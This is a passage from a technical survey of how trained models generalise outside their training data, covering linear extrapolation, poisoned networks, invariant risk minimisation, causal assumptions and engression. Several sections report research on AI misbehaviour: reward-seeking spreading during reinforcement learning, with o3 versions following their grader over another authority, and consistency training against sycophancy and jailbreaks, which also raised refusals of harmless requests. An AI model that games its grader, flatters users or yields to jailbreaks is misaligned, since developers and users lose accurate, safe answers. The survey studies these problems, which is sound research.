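The support-invariance argument does not cover the second term, which depends on the weights alone. Two models that agree on the whole support can have different weights, and therefore different values of $J$.

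In the running example, we can write the extra ReLU unit in $g(x) = x + 100\max(0, x-1)$ as $a\max(0, w(x-1))$ with $aw = 100$. If the penalty excludes biases, setting $a = 100$ and $w = 1$ adds 10,001 to the sum of squares, while $a = w = 10$ computes the same function and adds only 200, the least possible. With $\rho = 0.001$, the criterion is therefore at least 0.2 higher for $g$ than for $f$ if the two networks are otherwise the same, so the choice between their outputs at $x = 2$ now affects the criterion.

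The penalty does this without any information about $x = 2$. If the true relation turned sharply upwards at $x = 1$, the training data would be the same and the criterion would still rank $f$ first. Statisticians often call such penalties priors, because they encode an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which functions are plausible.

### Straight lines beyond the data

ReLU networks are biased toward linear extrapolation. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) on each. As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, it eventually enters a last region and stays there, so from then on the output follows a straight line.

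*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) showed that trained networks become linear much sooner than the region-counting argument requires. Its main theorem proves that when a network with one hidden layer is trained by gradient descent in the kernel regime, its predictions quickly approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. In the paper's experiments, predictions became linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. For example, a network that learned $y = x^2$ on inputs up to 1 and then continued in a straight line with a slope of 2 would return 3 at $x = 2$ and 19 at $x = 10$, where the correct values are 4 and 100. If the true relation is linear and the training inputs are diverse enough, the same bias helps the network extrapolate well.

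*Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that this 2020 result does not automatically carry over to the smooth units in current use, such as GELU. The behaviour of a single GELU unit, which grows linearly on one side and approaches zero on the other, was a poor guide to the behaviour of the measured network, which diverged on both sides. A likely reason is that a network contains units facing in both directions.

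Other architectures do not share the bias towards straight lines. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a survey of networks that multiply internal values together, reports a theorem on polynomial networks and concludes that they can extrapolate to non-linear functions. Changing the architecture changes how the network extrapolates, even if the data and the loss stay the same. A developer who knows that the true relation is quadratic can therefore choose an architecture that suits it.

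All these results concern numerical inputs that grow larger than those in training. A new prompt usually combines familiar tokens in an unfamiliar way, which is not obviously comparable to increasing a numerical input, so the theorems are of little help with language models.

### Networks that fit the data and fail the test

One might suspect that networks generalise well simply because badly generalising ones are hard to represent or lie far from where training starts. An experiment from 2019 ruled this out for some small networks. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, searched deliberately for networks that fit the training data and fail on everything else. They added a second term to the loss, computed on a separate "poison" set from the same distribution, which rewarded wrong answers:

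$$L(\theta) = (1-\beta)\,\underset{\text{training set}}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x,y)\big] + \beta\,\underset{\text{poison set}}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[-\log(1 - p_\theta(x,y))\big]$$

Here $p_\theta(x,y)$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, and $\beta$ sets the share of poisoned examples. A large enough network can bring both terms close to zero.

The main task was to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral, the "swiss roll". Ordinary training reached perfect accuracy on the training points and 98.5 per cent on test points. Huang and colleagues then started the poisoned search from the weights at every tenth pass through the data. They found networks near every starting point that had near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53 per cent, where guessing gives 50. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network scored 97.1 per cent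 on the test and a poisoned one scored 28.2, although both classified every training image correctly and had the same architecture, initial weights and other settings.

The particular optimiser seems to explain only part of this. Huang and colleagues trained an image classifier with 13 methods, two of which did not use gradients in the usual way. All 13 resulting classifiers generalised far better than a linear model that also fitted its training data perfectly. The linear model scored only 49 per cent, while a neural network with about as many parameters scored 92 per cent on the same task.

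Their explanation is that good solutions lie in wide basins, and bad ones in narrow basins, where a basin is a region of parameter space in which the loss stays low. For the house numbers, they estimated that the good basins were larger in volume by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. A small difference in width is enough to produce that gap, because in a space with 270,000 dimensions, a basin that is 10 per cent narrower in every direction has a volume about 12,000 orders of magnitude smaller. Even so, almost any search is more likely to end in the larger basin.

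*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) confirms part of this account and corrects another part. On two further image datasets, poisoned solutions again usually had much smaller basins. The paper also compares networks trained on 1, 10 and 100 per cent of MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. All three networks fit the smallest training set. The network trained on 1 per cent had the widest basin, measured by the loss on that set alone, and the worst test accuracy. Better solutions existed, but training on the small set did not find them. A wide basin therefore helps to predict which solution training will find, but it does not show that the solution is the best one available.

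Huang and colleagues had built their own example where the bias leads training to the wrong solution. They arranged points of two classes in rings so close together that the natural circular boundary had to pass very near many points. A small change in the weights would then misclassify those points, so the circular solution lies in a narrow basin. Training instead found irregular boundaries that picked out individual points.

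*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* cites the poisoned networks as evidence that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want". The evidence for this is very good for fresh inputs from the training distribution. But the test points and the poison set in these experiments both came from that distribution, so the results do not show which continuation training selects outside its support. The a-and-b experiment by Reizinger and colleagues did test inputs outside the support, and there the bias favoured the intended rule but did not make it reliable.

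### Simplicity, and what counts as simple

The most common summary of all these biases is that training favours simple functions. In the kernel regime we can say exactly what this means. Before convergence, the correction in the formula is incomplete. If we split the targets into separate patterns (the eigenvectors of $K$), each with a strength $\kappa$, then after training for time $t$ the network has learned a share

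$$1 - e^{-\eta\kappa t}$$

of each pattern. When $\eta t = 1$, it has learned more than 99.99 per cent of a pattern with strength 10 and less than 10 per cent of one with strength 0.1. The weak pattern needs about fifty times as much training to reach 99 per cent. "Simple" patterns here are the ones that the kernel makes strong.

Researchers have found that models learn in a similar order outside this regime. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues review studies in which small transformers first learn which token tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and only later structures such as nested brackets. They worry that when instructions are as complicated as human values, a rule of thumb that complies on most training inputs may be much simpler than the objective the developers intended. Training may then find that rule first and perhaps stay there.

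A preference for simplicity is hard to turn into predictions, because simplicity has several meanings. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* notes that if a simple hypothesis is one with a short description in an efficient language, and an efficient language is one that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions, then calling a hypothesis simple only repeats that it is likely. The essay favours measured biases, such as one towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little as their inputs change. Even in the example with two equal features, different measures of simplicity lead to different predictions. Minimising the norm selects $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which predicts 0 at $(1, -1)$, while minimising the number of nonzero weights selects either $(1, 0)$, which predicts 1, or $(0, 1)$, which predicts −1.

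### Complexity against fit

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a definition of complexity that does not depend on anyone's choice of language. It belongs to Bayesian statistics. One starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, and raises the probability of the settings that predict the data well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the theory to compare whole regions of parameter space. Let $u$ be the best solution in a region $U$, with average loss $\ell_n(u)$ on $n$ examples. Under some technical conditions, the weight $Z_n(U)$ that the region receives satisfies

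$$-\log Z_n(U) \approx n\,\ell_n(u) + \lambda(u)\log n$$

The region with the smaller total is more probable. The local learning coefficient $\lambda(u)$ measures complexity by the shape of the basin, and it is low for broad basins.

Suppose $u$ is simple and slightly inaccurate, while $v$ is accurate and complex. The first term grows much faster than the second, so $v$ wins in the end, but $u$ is more probable as long as

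$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\lambda(v) - \lambda(u)}{\ell_n(u) - \ell_n(v)}$$

If the losses differ by 0.001 and the coefficients by 10, the simple solution remains favoured until there are about 117,000 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are concerned with the case where $v$ is the behaviour the developers intended and $u$ is a shortcut. They note that with enough data, the developers get what they specified.

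That reassurance depends on the difference in loss. If $u$ and $v$ agree on the whole support, their losses are equal for every $n$, and only the complexity term remains. The odds in favour of the simpler solution are then roughly $n^{\lambda(v) - \lambda(u)}$. If the coefficients differ by one half, the odds are about 100 to 1 after 10,000 examples and 1,000 to 1 after a million. More data of the same kind strengthen this preference and never reverse it, even if the simpler solution is not the intended one.

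In Bayesian inference, the prior alone can determine a model's predictions outside the training distribution. Take the models $x + c\max(0, x-1)$, where only $c$ is unknown. If all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, every value of $c$ fits them equally well, so the posterior for $c$ is the same as the prior. If that prior has a standard deviation of 1, so does the output at $x = 2$, even after a billion examples. Gradient descent on the training loss would likewise leave $c$ at its initial value.

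Some evidence suggests that it is useful to compare ordinary training to Bayesian inference, although the two are different and training need not end at the most probable weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in their prompts. The networks first approached a general solution with low estimated complexity and only later moved to one that memorised the training problems. With more training, they changed much as a Bayesian learner would, in theory, with more data.

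### Which traits spread during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, and training makes the attempts with higher reward more common. The starting model therefore influences the training data, and training cannot reinforce a strategy that the model never tries. Several strategies may also earn the same reward.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues study this competition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They ask which pressures make some traits more common during training. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses these pressures as measurable quantities, and they tested it on several training pipelines. One trait that could spread is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what the grader will reward and then does that.

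A standard equation for competing traits, the replicator equation, shows how the training history can decide between strategies that end up equally good. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that use a trait. The equation is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}$$

where the right-hand side is the difference in average reward between attempts with the trait and attempts without it. Suppose the difference is 0.2 for 50 units of time, after which both kinds of attempt earn full reward. The odds of the trait rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and then stop changing. A trait that began in one attempt in 10,000 ends up in 69 per cent of them, and one that began in one in a million ends up in 2 per cent. Both models have perfect reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores this dependence on the starting model, including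 "rich-get-richer" dynamics, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise treats the outcome as a product of selection and of implicit priors.

*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a developer divides the same amount of training among 100 environments instead of 10, a trick that works in only one environment gets a tenth as much practice, but a habit that carries over between environments still benefits from all the training. The essay simulates this with a toy model in which perfect performance is possible with or without reward-seeking. Even when reward-seeking was very rare at the start, it became dominant with enough environments. The number needed formed a nearly straight line when plotted against reward-seeking's initial frequency on logarithmic scales. The simulation assumes that reward-seeking gives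 an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the specific skills do. Its author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic. The model also doesn't show whether a reward-seeker would behave badly in deployment, which depends on what it thinks the grader would reward there.

Evidence from language models is mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught them that their grader and some other authority called for different things. The later versions followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect did not appear in an attempt to reproduce it with the open model Olmo 3. Both results may be right, because the two models were trained differently.

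Reward-seeking is only one way a trained agent can generalise. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using more than 100 training pipelines, and observed them in over 250 environments outside the training distribution. Salient features drove how the agents generalised. A developer who knows this may be able to predict what an agent will pursue in a new environment, but the agent will pursue the intended goal only if the salient feature corresponds to that goal.

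## Assumptions that link training and test distributions

Most research on out-of-distribution generalisation assumes some relation between the training inputs and the new ones, because whether a trained model's outputs on new inputs are right depends on that relation. If the assumption is true and strong enough, the training data determine the right answer even for inputs they do not contain.

### Similar inputs are not enough

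In domain adaptation, a learner gets labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution $Q$, and has to label the test inputs. Shai Ben-David and three colleagues proved in 2010 that having the same rule connect inputs to labels in both distributions is not enough for this to succeed, even together with one of two further assumptions. The first is that the two sets of inputs are hard to tell apart using any classifier the learner can choose from, and the second is that one of those classifiers does well on both distributions.

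For example, suppose the training inputs are the odd multiples of 0.001 between 0 and 1, the test inputs are the even multiples, and the learner chooses among thresholds ("yes up to $t$, no beyond it"). Any interval contains almost equal numbers of both, so no threshold can be used to distinguish the two distributions. Every training label is "yes", but the test labels may be all "yes" or all "no". Since no input occurs in both sets, a single labelling rule could produce the training labels and either set of test labels. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so the threshold it chooses misclassifies test inputs in at least one of them.

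Suppose instead that some threshold labels every input correctly, but the training inputs lie below 0.5 and the test inputs above it. If all training labels are "yes", the thresholds 0.5 and 1 both fit the training data perfectly but disagree on every test input.

Similar inputs and a good shared classifier are enough in combination. Let $d$ be the largest amount by which the probability that two classifiers disagree can differ between $P$ and $Q$. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest sum of training and test error that any one classifier achieves. Then every classifier $h$ in the class satisfies

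$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le \mathrm{err}_P(h) + d + \lambda$$

The proof uses the classifier $h^*$ that achieves $\lambda$. On test inputs, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $d$ higher in testing than in training, and in training they disagree only where one of them is wrong. In the example with alternating points, $d$ is at most 0.002, but $\lambda$ is 1 if the test labels are all "no". In the example with separate halves, $\lambda$ is 0 but $d$ is 1. A learner can estimate $d$ from unlabelled inputs, but $\lambda$ depends on the test labels, so the learner has to assume that it is small.

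Ben-David and Ruth Urner showed in 2012 that adaptation can require very large samples even under very strong assumptions. Suppose a random half of a million possible inputs have the label "yes", training covers all of them evenly, and the test inputs come either only from the "yes" half or only from the "no" half. One constant answer is then right for every test input, and the test density is never more than twice the training density. But because the labels follow no pattern, the learner can tell which answer is right only if some input appears in both samples. With 100 labelled examples and 100 test inputs, the chance of that is about 1 per cent. The required sample grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs, so it has no upper limit.

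### Invariance and the coloured digits

In domain generalisation, the learner gets no test inputs, but it has labelled data from several sources, called environments, such as different hospitals or years. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) assumes that some features have the same relation to the target in every environment, including the test environment, and that misleading features can be identified because their relation to the target varies between the training environments.

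Their main example, coloured MNIST, uses images of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, but the researchers flip 25 per cent of the labels. They then colour each image red or green. The colour matches the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in testing.

Every combination of colour and digit occurs in training, so the loss can distinguish the two features, but it is lower for the wrong one. A model that follows colour is wrong on 15 per cent of the pooled training images, compared with 25 per cent for a model that follows the digit. In testing, the colour model is wrong on 90 per cent of images and the digit model is still wrong on 25 per cent. When colour and digit point to different labels, colour is right about 65 per cent of the time in the pooled training data but only about 4 per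 cent of the time in testing. More data from the same two environments would only strengthen the evidence for following colour.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features, and a final classifier $w$. It requires the same classifier to be the best possible one in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} L_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } L_e(\,\cdot \circ \Phi) \text{ for every training environment } e$$

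If the labels are −1 and 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction from colour alone is ±0.6 in one training environment and ±0.8 in the other, so no single classifier based on colour is optimal in both. The best prediction from the digit alone is ±0.5 in both. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce the problem to these two binary features and prove that only two predictors satisfy the constraint, one that uses the digit alone and one that always outputs zero. Any two environments in which colour matches the label at different rates are enough to rule out all other predictors.

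The exact problem is hard to optimise, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty:

$$\sum_e \left[ L_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} L_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

The derivative shows whether scaling all the model's outputs up or down would lower the loss in environment $e$. A model that outputs ±0.7 according to colour is overconfident in one environment, where the derivative is 0.07, and too cautious in the other, where it is −0.07, so its penalty is $0.0098\lambda$. The digit model has no penalty, but its loss is 0.24 higher, so its loss plus penalty is lower than this colour model's once $\lambda$ exceeds about 25.

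With neural networks, the method came close to the ideal:

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM with the penalty | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal digit-only model | 75% | 75% |

However, Kamath and colleagues point out that the researchers chose the settings for IRM partly by accuracy in the test environment. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the task with squared loss and chose the settings by the training objective instead, the selected model had a higher test loss than one that always outputs zero.

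### How invariance fails

The penalty is weaker than the constraint it replaces. Suppose the digit is right 90 per cent of the time everywhere, and colour disagrees with the label at a rate $\beta$ that varies between environments. A model outputs $u$ when digit and colour agree and $v$ when they conflict, with the sign that the digit indicates. The derivative in the penalty is zero when

$$u^2(0.9 - 0.8\beta) + v^2(0.1 + 0.8\beta) = u(0.9 - \beta) + v(\beta - 0.1)$$

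If this holds for two different values of $\beta$, the terms in $\beta$ must match, which requires either $u = v$ or $u + v = 1.25$. The case $u = v$ gives the digit-only solution, 0.8, and the zero solution. But the model with $u = 0.956$ and $v = 0.294$ also satisfies the equation for every $\beta$, and it relies on colour. With training rates of 0.2 and 0.25, it has the lowest training loss of all the solutions. When $\beta$ rises to 0.9, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the digit-only model. Kamath and colleagues found a milder version of this failure in networks trained on images, where training with the penalty did only about as well as ordinary training.

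Even IRM's exact objective can require many environments to exclude misleading features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies misleading features whose average is the label $y$ times a vector $\mu_e$ that depends on the environment. Suppose there are two such features, each with variance 1, and $\mu_e$ is $(2, 1)$ in one environment and $(1, 2)$ in another. Each feature is more informative in one environment than in the other, but their sum averages $3y$ in both. A classifier that uses the sum therefore satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than one that ignores both features. A third environment with $\mu_e = (3, 1)$ rules out this classifier, because the sum averages $4y$ there. No other combination of the two features satisfies the constraint in all three environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for linear models,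 IRM generally finds the right predictor if there are more environments than misleading features, and otherwise finds one that uses misleading features.

For nonlinear models, extra environments do not solve the problem unless they cover nearly all the possibilities. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that equals the ideal invariant predictor inside a ball around each training environment's average and the ordinary predictor everywhere else. With $d$ misleading features, the balls can be chosen to miss at most a fraction $e^{-d/8}$ of the training data, which is about four in a million for $d = 100$, so the invariance penalty is also tiny. In a new environment far from all the balls, the constructed predictor matches the ordinary one on almost every input. If the misleading features there are associated strongly enough with the opposite label, its error rate can exceed 97 per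 cent.

This construction is the rare-input version of the support-invariance argument. The exact version also applies to IRM, because IRM's objective and constraint depend only on averages over the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues accept this in the dialogue that closes their paper. They see no reason to expect generalisation outside the combined training supports without prior knowledge. Kamath and colleagues cite *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) for the related argument that IRM can beat ordinary training only if the environments' supports overlap substantially.

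IRM is also of little use when a shortcut works almost perfectly in every training environment. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the total training loss is at most $\delta$, the squared derivative that IRM penalises is at most $2L\delta$ in each environment, where $L$ limits how fast the derivative can change. If colour always matched the label, a model that used only colour could therefore have zero loss and zero penalty. Yoshida and Slavakis propose penalties that simulate more varied environments and report that these consistently did better than earlier versions of IRM.

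Other invariance penalties differ in whether they can remove a shortcut completely. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026), a simple model gives each feature a predictive strength $a$ and a sensitivity $\gamma$ to the environment. With weight decay $\mu$, a penalty that is quadratic in the weights eliminates the feature once its strength reaches

$$\lambda_c = \frac{a^2/\mu - \mu}{\gamma}$$

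If a shortcut with $\gamma = 1$ and a stable feature with $\gamma = 0.1$ both have $a = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.1$, their thresholds are 2.4 and 24. Any penalty strength between these values removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature. A quartic penalty shrinks the shortcut without removing it. The calculation assumes the sensitivities are known, but according to the paper, finitely many environments do not identify them uniquely without further structural assumptions.

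*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark, and used it to compare nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best results on every dataset. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports average accuracies across five of these datasets of 63.3 per cent for ordinary training and 61.6 per cent for IRM. On coloured MNIST with the colours reversed, *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports 21.1 per cent for ordinary training, 21.5 per cent for IRM and 59.9 per cent for the paper's own method.

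Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the latter a co-inventor of IRM, conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings without access to the test environment. The results do not show that invariance is a false assumption, because the linear theory gives little reason to expect IRM to succeed on the five image datasets. Each dataset contains only four or six environments, and photographs probably have many more misleading features than that.

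### Preparing for the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the average loss with the worst loss over a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions that might occur in testing:

$$\min_f \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} L_Q(f)$$

If the test distribution belongs to $\mathcal{U}$, the loss on it cannot exceed this worst case, but $\mathcal{U}$ is hard to choose. A common choice is the set of all mixtures of the training environments, which makes the inner maximum equal to the loss in the worst environment. On the coloured digits, the colour rule's worst training error is 20 per cent and the digit rule's is 25 per cent, so this method still selects the colour rule. If $\mathcal{U}$ also contained the environment with reversed colours, the colour rule's worst error would be 90 per cent and the method would select the digit rule.

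Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the solution of this robust problem is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training losses. If every environment gives a region probability zero, so does every mixture of them. Robust training on the interval from 0 to 1 therefore cannot distinguish $f(x) = x$ from $g(x) = x + 100\max(0, x-1)$. Sets that bound the density ratio or the KL divergence between $Q$ and $P$ have the same limitation, because both quantities are infinite if $Q$ gives positive probability to a region where $P$ gives none.

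Other sets allow inputs to move. If each training input may move by up to 0.5, the set includes inputs up to 1.5, but the method then needs targets for the moved inputs. Methods often keep the original target, so an input moved from 1 to 1.5 still has the target 1. This is sensible for slightly altered photographs but wrong if the true relation is $y = x$.

Risk extrapolation, a method from Krueger and colleagues which Yoshida and Slavakis build on, allows negative weights on training environments. It works well on the coloured digits because the probability of each combination of digit, label and colour changes linearly with the colour rate. Since $8 \times 0.8 - 7 \times 0.9 = 0.1$, the test distribution is exactly eight times the 80 per cent environment minus seven times the 90 per cent one. The colour rule's test error is therefore $8 \times 0.2 - 7 \times 0.1 = 0.9$. The method can select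 the digit with less extrapolation, because any weight below −0.5 raises the colour rule's worst-case error above the digit rule's 25 per cent.

This approach assumes that the test environment lies on the line through the training environments. Even with negative weights, combining the training environments gives zero probability to any region where they all have zero probability, because a weighted sum of zeros is zero.

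Kamath and colleagues examine when such families of environments are informative, describing each environment by a parameter such as the colour rate. If there are finitely many inputs and targets and all their probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter, almost any two environments are enough to identify every invariance of the family. If the probabilities are only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the probabilities can change differently outside the range those environments cover. The same difference between analytic and continuous functions arose earlier for the functions a model can represent, and here it applies to how the environments vary.

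### Causal and additive structure

Causal models give a reason to expect some relations to stay the same between training and test. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) explains that a structural causal model computes each variable from its direct causes and outside noise. An intervention replaces one of these computations and leaves the others unchanged.

In an example by Arjovsky and colleagues, $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

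$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1$$

$X_1$ also has variance $\sigma^2$. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both variables is about $0.09X_1 + 0.91X_2$ when $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $0.05X_1 + 0.95X_2$ when $\sigma^2 = 20$. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ in both cases. If someone sets $X_2$ to one million, the predictor fitted at $\sigma^2 = 10$ is off by about 900,000, while the error of the causal predictor does not change.

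The causal predictor is correct at values of $X_2$ that never occurred in training because it does not use $X_2$. If $X_1$ moves far outside its training range, the predictor stays correct only if the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ is still linear there. The example also requires that an intervention does not change how $Y$ is computed.

Observations are often not enough to determine which causal model is correct. Cho describes one model in which an input affects the outcome through two intermediate variables, and another in which it acts through only one. Both give the outcome the same distribution for every input, so no amount of data on inputs and outcomes can distinguish them. But blocking one of the two pathways in the first model changes the outcome, and the second model has no such pathway to block.

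If a quantity is a sum of parts that each depend on one input, training data on some combinations of inputs can determine its value for combinations not seen in training. Suppose delivery time is the sum of a part that depends only on the warehouse and a part that depends only on the destination. If warehouse A takes 5 days to reach Leeds and 7 to reach Cork, and warehouse B takes 6 days to reach Leeds, then B must take $6 + 7 - 5 = 8$ days to reach Cork. With 100 warehouses and 100 destinations, 199 well-chosen combinations determine all 10,000.

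The condition is that the observed combinations connect all the warehouses and destinations into one network. Suppose two additive models agree on every observed combination. Their difference is a sum $u(\text{warehouse}) + v(\text{destination})$ that is zero for each observed pair. Because the observed pairs link all the places, $u$ must be the same number for every warehouse and $v$ must be minus that number for every destination, so the models agree on all pairs. If the network has two separate parts, adding a day to every warehouse's term and subtracting a day from every destination's term in one part leaves all observed times the same but changes the predicted times for deliveries between the two parts.

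If each warehouse had served only its own town, the links would be unconnected and no new combination would follow. The assumption also fails if the parts interact, for example if a ferry connects B directly to Cork. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest more general compositional assumptions for the same purpose. Such assumptions may partly explain why language models succeed on new prompts, which mostly combine familiar words and constructions, but nobody has listed the parts or the rules for combining them.

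### Learning from the noise

Engression, a method developed by the statisticians Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen, gives a more surprising result. It uses random variation in the targets to determine a function slightly beyond the training inputs. Its central assumption is that the noise affects the input before the function acts on it:

$$y = g(x + \eta)$$

Here $g$ is continuous and strictly increasing, and the noise $\eta$ has median zero and does not depend on $x$. Suppose the training inputs cover the interval $[0, 1]$ and the noise is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, although the learner is not given this information.

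Since $g$ is increasing, the median target at any input $x$ is $g(x)$, so the data determine $g$ between 0 and 1. The 90th percentile of the targets at $x = 0$ is $g(q)$, where $q$ is the 90th percentile of the noise. Because $g$ is already determined on that interval, the learner can look up where $g$ takes this value and find that $q = 0.4$. At $x = 1$, the 90th percentile of the targets is $g(1 + 0.4)$, which gives the value of $g$ at 1.4. Repeating this for every percentile above the median determines $g$ up to 1.5, and with it the median target at any input up to 1.5.

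Under this assumption, the two functions from the running example produce different training data. At $x = 1$, the 90th percentile of the targets is 1.4 if $g(x) = x$ and 41.4 if $g$ includes the extra ReLU unit. Engression uses such differences by training a model to reproduce the whole distribution of targets at each input instead of only their average.

The data still do not determine the outputs for inputs beyond 1.5, including the output at 2. If the noise is added to the output instead, as in $y = g(x) + \eta$, the spread of targets at $x = 1$ contains no information about $g$ at larger inputs. Engression would still extrapolate, but its guarantee would no longer apply.

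Nzoyem (2026), in *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling*, compared engression with other methods on inputs outside the training range. One task was the function $\cos(10x) + 0.5x$ with a little noise. The other was to predict the reading of one air-quality sensor from another. The table gives mean squared errors outside the training range:

| Method | Cosine | Air quality |
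|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 2.37 | 0.228 |
| Gaussian process | 1.40 | 0.705 |
| Engression | 1.32 | 0.160 |
| Nzoyem's method | 0.35 | 0.138 |

The cosine function goes up and down, which violates engression's assumption, and engression did not fit it well even inside the training range. Three of the four methods did worse than predicting only the trend, $0.5x$, which would give an average error of about 0.5 over whole periods.

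Nzoyem's method divides the training inputs into rings around a central point and fits a straight line in each ring. It also learns a linear rule that turns each ring's line into the next ring's line, and applies it beyond the last ring. This assumes that the same linear rule continues outside the data, which is a strong assumption, although Nzoyem presents the method as free of explicit inductive biases. The assumption suits a regular wave but would fail for a function whose pattern changes at the edge of the training range.

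### Prompts that should get the same answer

Recent work on language models mostly assumes that certain changes to a prompt should not change the answer. If the correct answer is the same for $x$ and for a transformed input $T(x)$, then correct answers on a set of inputs determine the answers on the transformed set. For example, if we know that the target is the same for $x$ and $-x$, data between 0 and 1 also determine the answers between −1 and 0, but not the answer at 2.

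Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, apply this to two kinds of irrelevant text. Sycophancy means that a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The method takes a plain prompt, records the model's own answer $y$ to it, and trains the model to give that answer to the same prompt with the extra text added:

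$$-\log p_\theta\big(y_{\text{plain}} \mid \text{prompt with extra text}\big)$$

A variant trains the model's internal activations to match instead of its answers. The jailbreak training set contained only about 830 to 1,330 prompts, which the original model refused in their plain form but answered with the jailbreak. The test used a mixture of familiar and new jailbreaks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results were:

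| Version | Successful jailbreaks, ClearHarm | Successful jailbreaks, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Matching answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Training on matching answers stopped most jailbreaks, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. These requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so the figures overstate how often the model would refuse harmless requests in ordinary use. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of acceptable requests would reduce these refusals. The gains against sycophancy were smaller for this model, whose rate of resisting the user's wrong suggestion rose from 86.0 to 89.2 per cent. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose from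 67.8 to 79.5 per cent.

The method can only spread behaviour that the model already has. Irpan and colleagues note that it could make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only prompts whose plain version got a safe response. The assumption is also false whenever the added text changes what a good answer would be. And the loss covers only the transformations in the training set, so success against a new jailbreak still depends on how the model generalises from them.

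Consistency training assumes that the answer to the plain prompt is right. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a multiple-choice or similar version of a problem as an anchor, because a program can check the answer. Other versions are open-ended, so another language model has to judge the answers, and its scores are less reliable.

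One could simply penalise differences between the average losses on the two versions. But if the loss is 0.1 on the anchor and 0.5 on the open version, making the anchor worse reduces the difference just as well as making the open version better. The researchers therefore treat the anchor's loss as a fixed number when they compute the gradient of the penalty:

$$\sum_{c\, \neq\, \text{anchor}} \big(R_c - \mathrm{fixed}(R_{\text{anchor}})\big)^2$$

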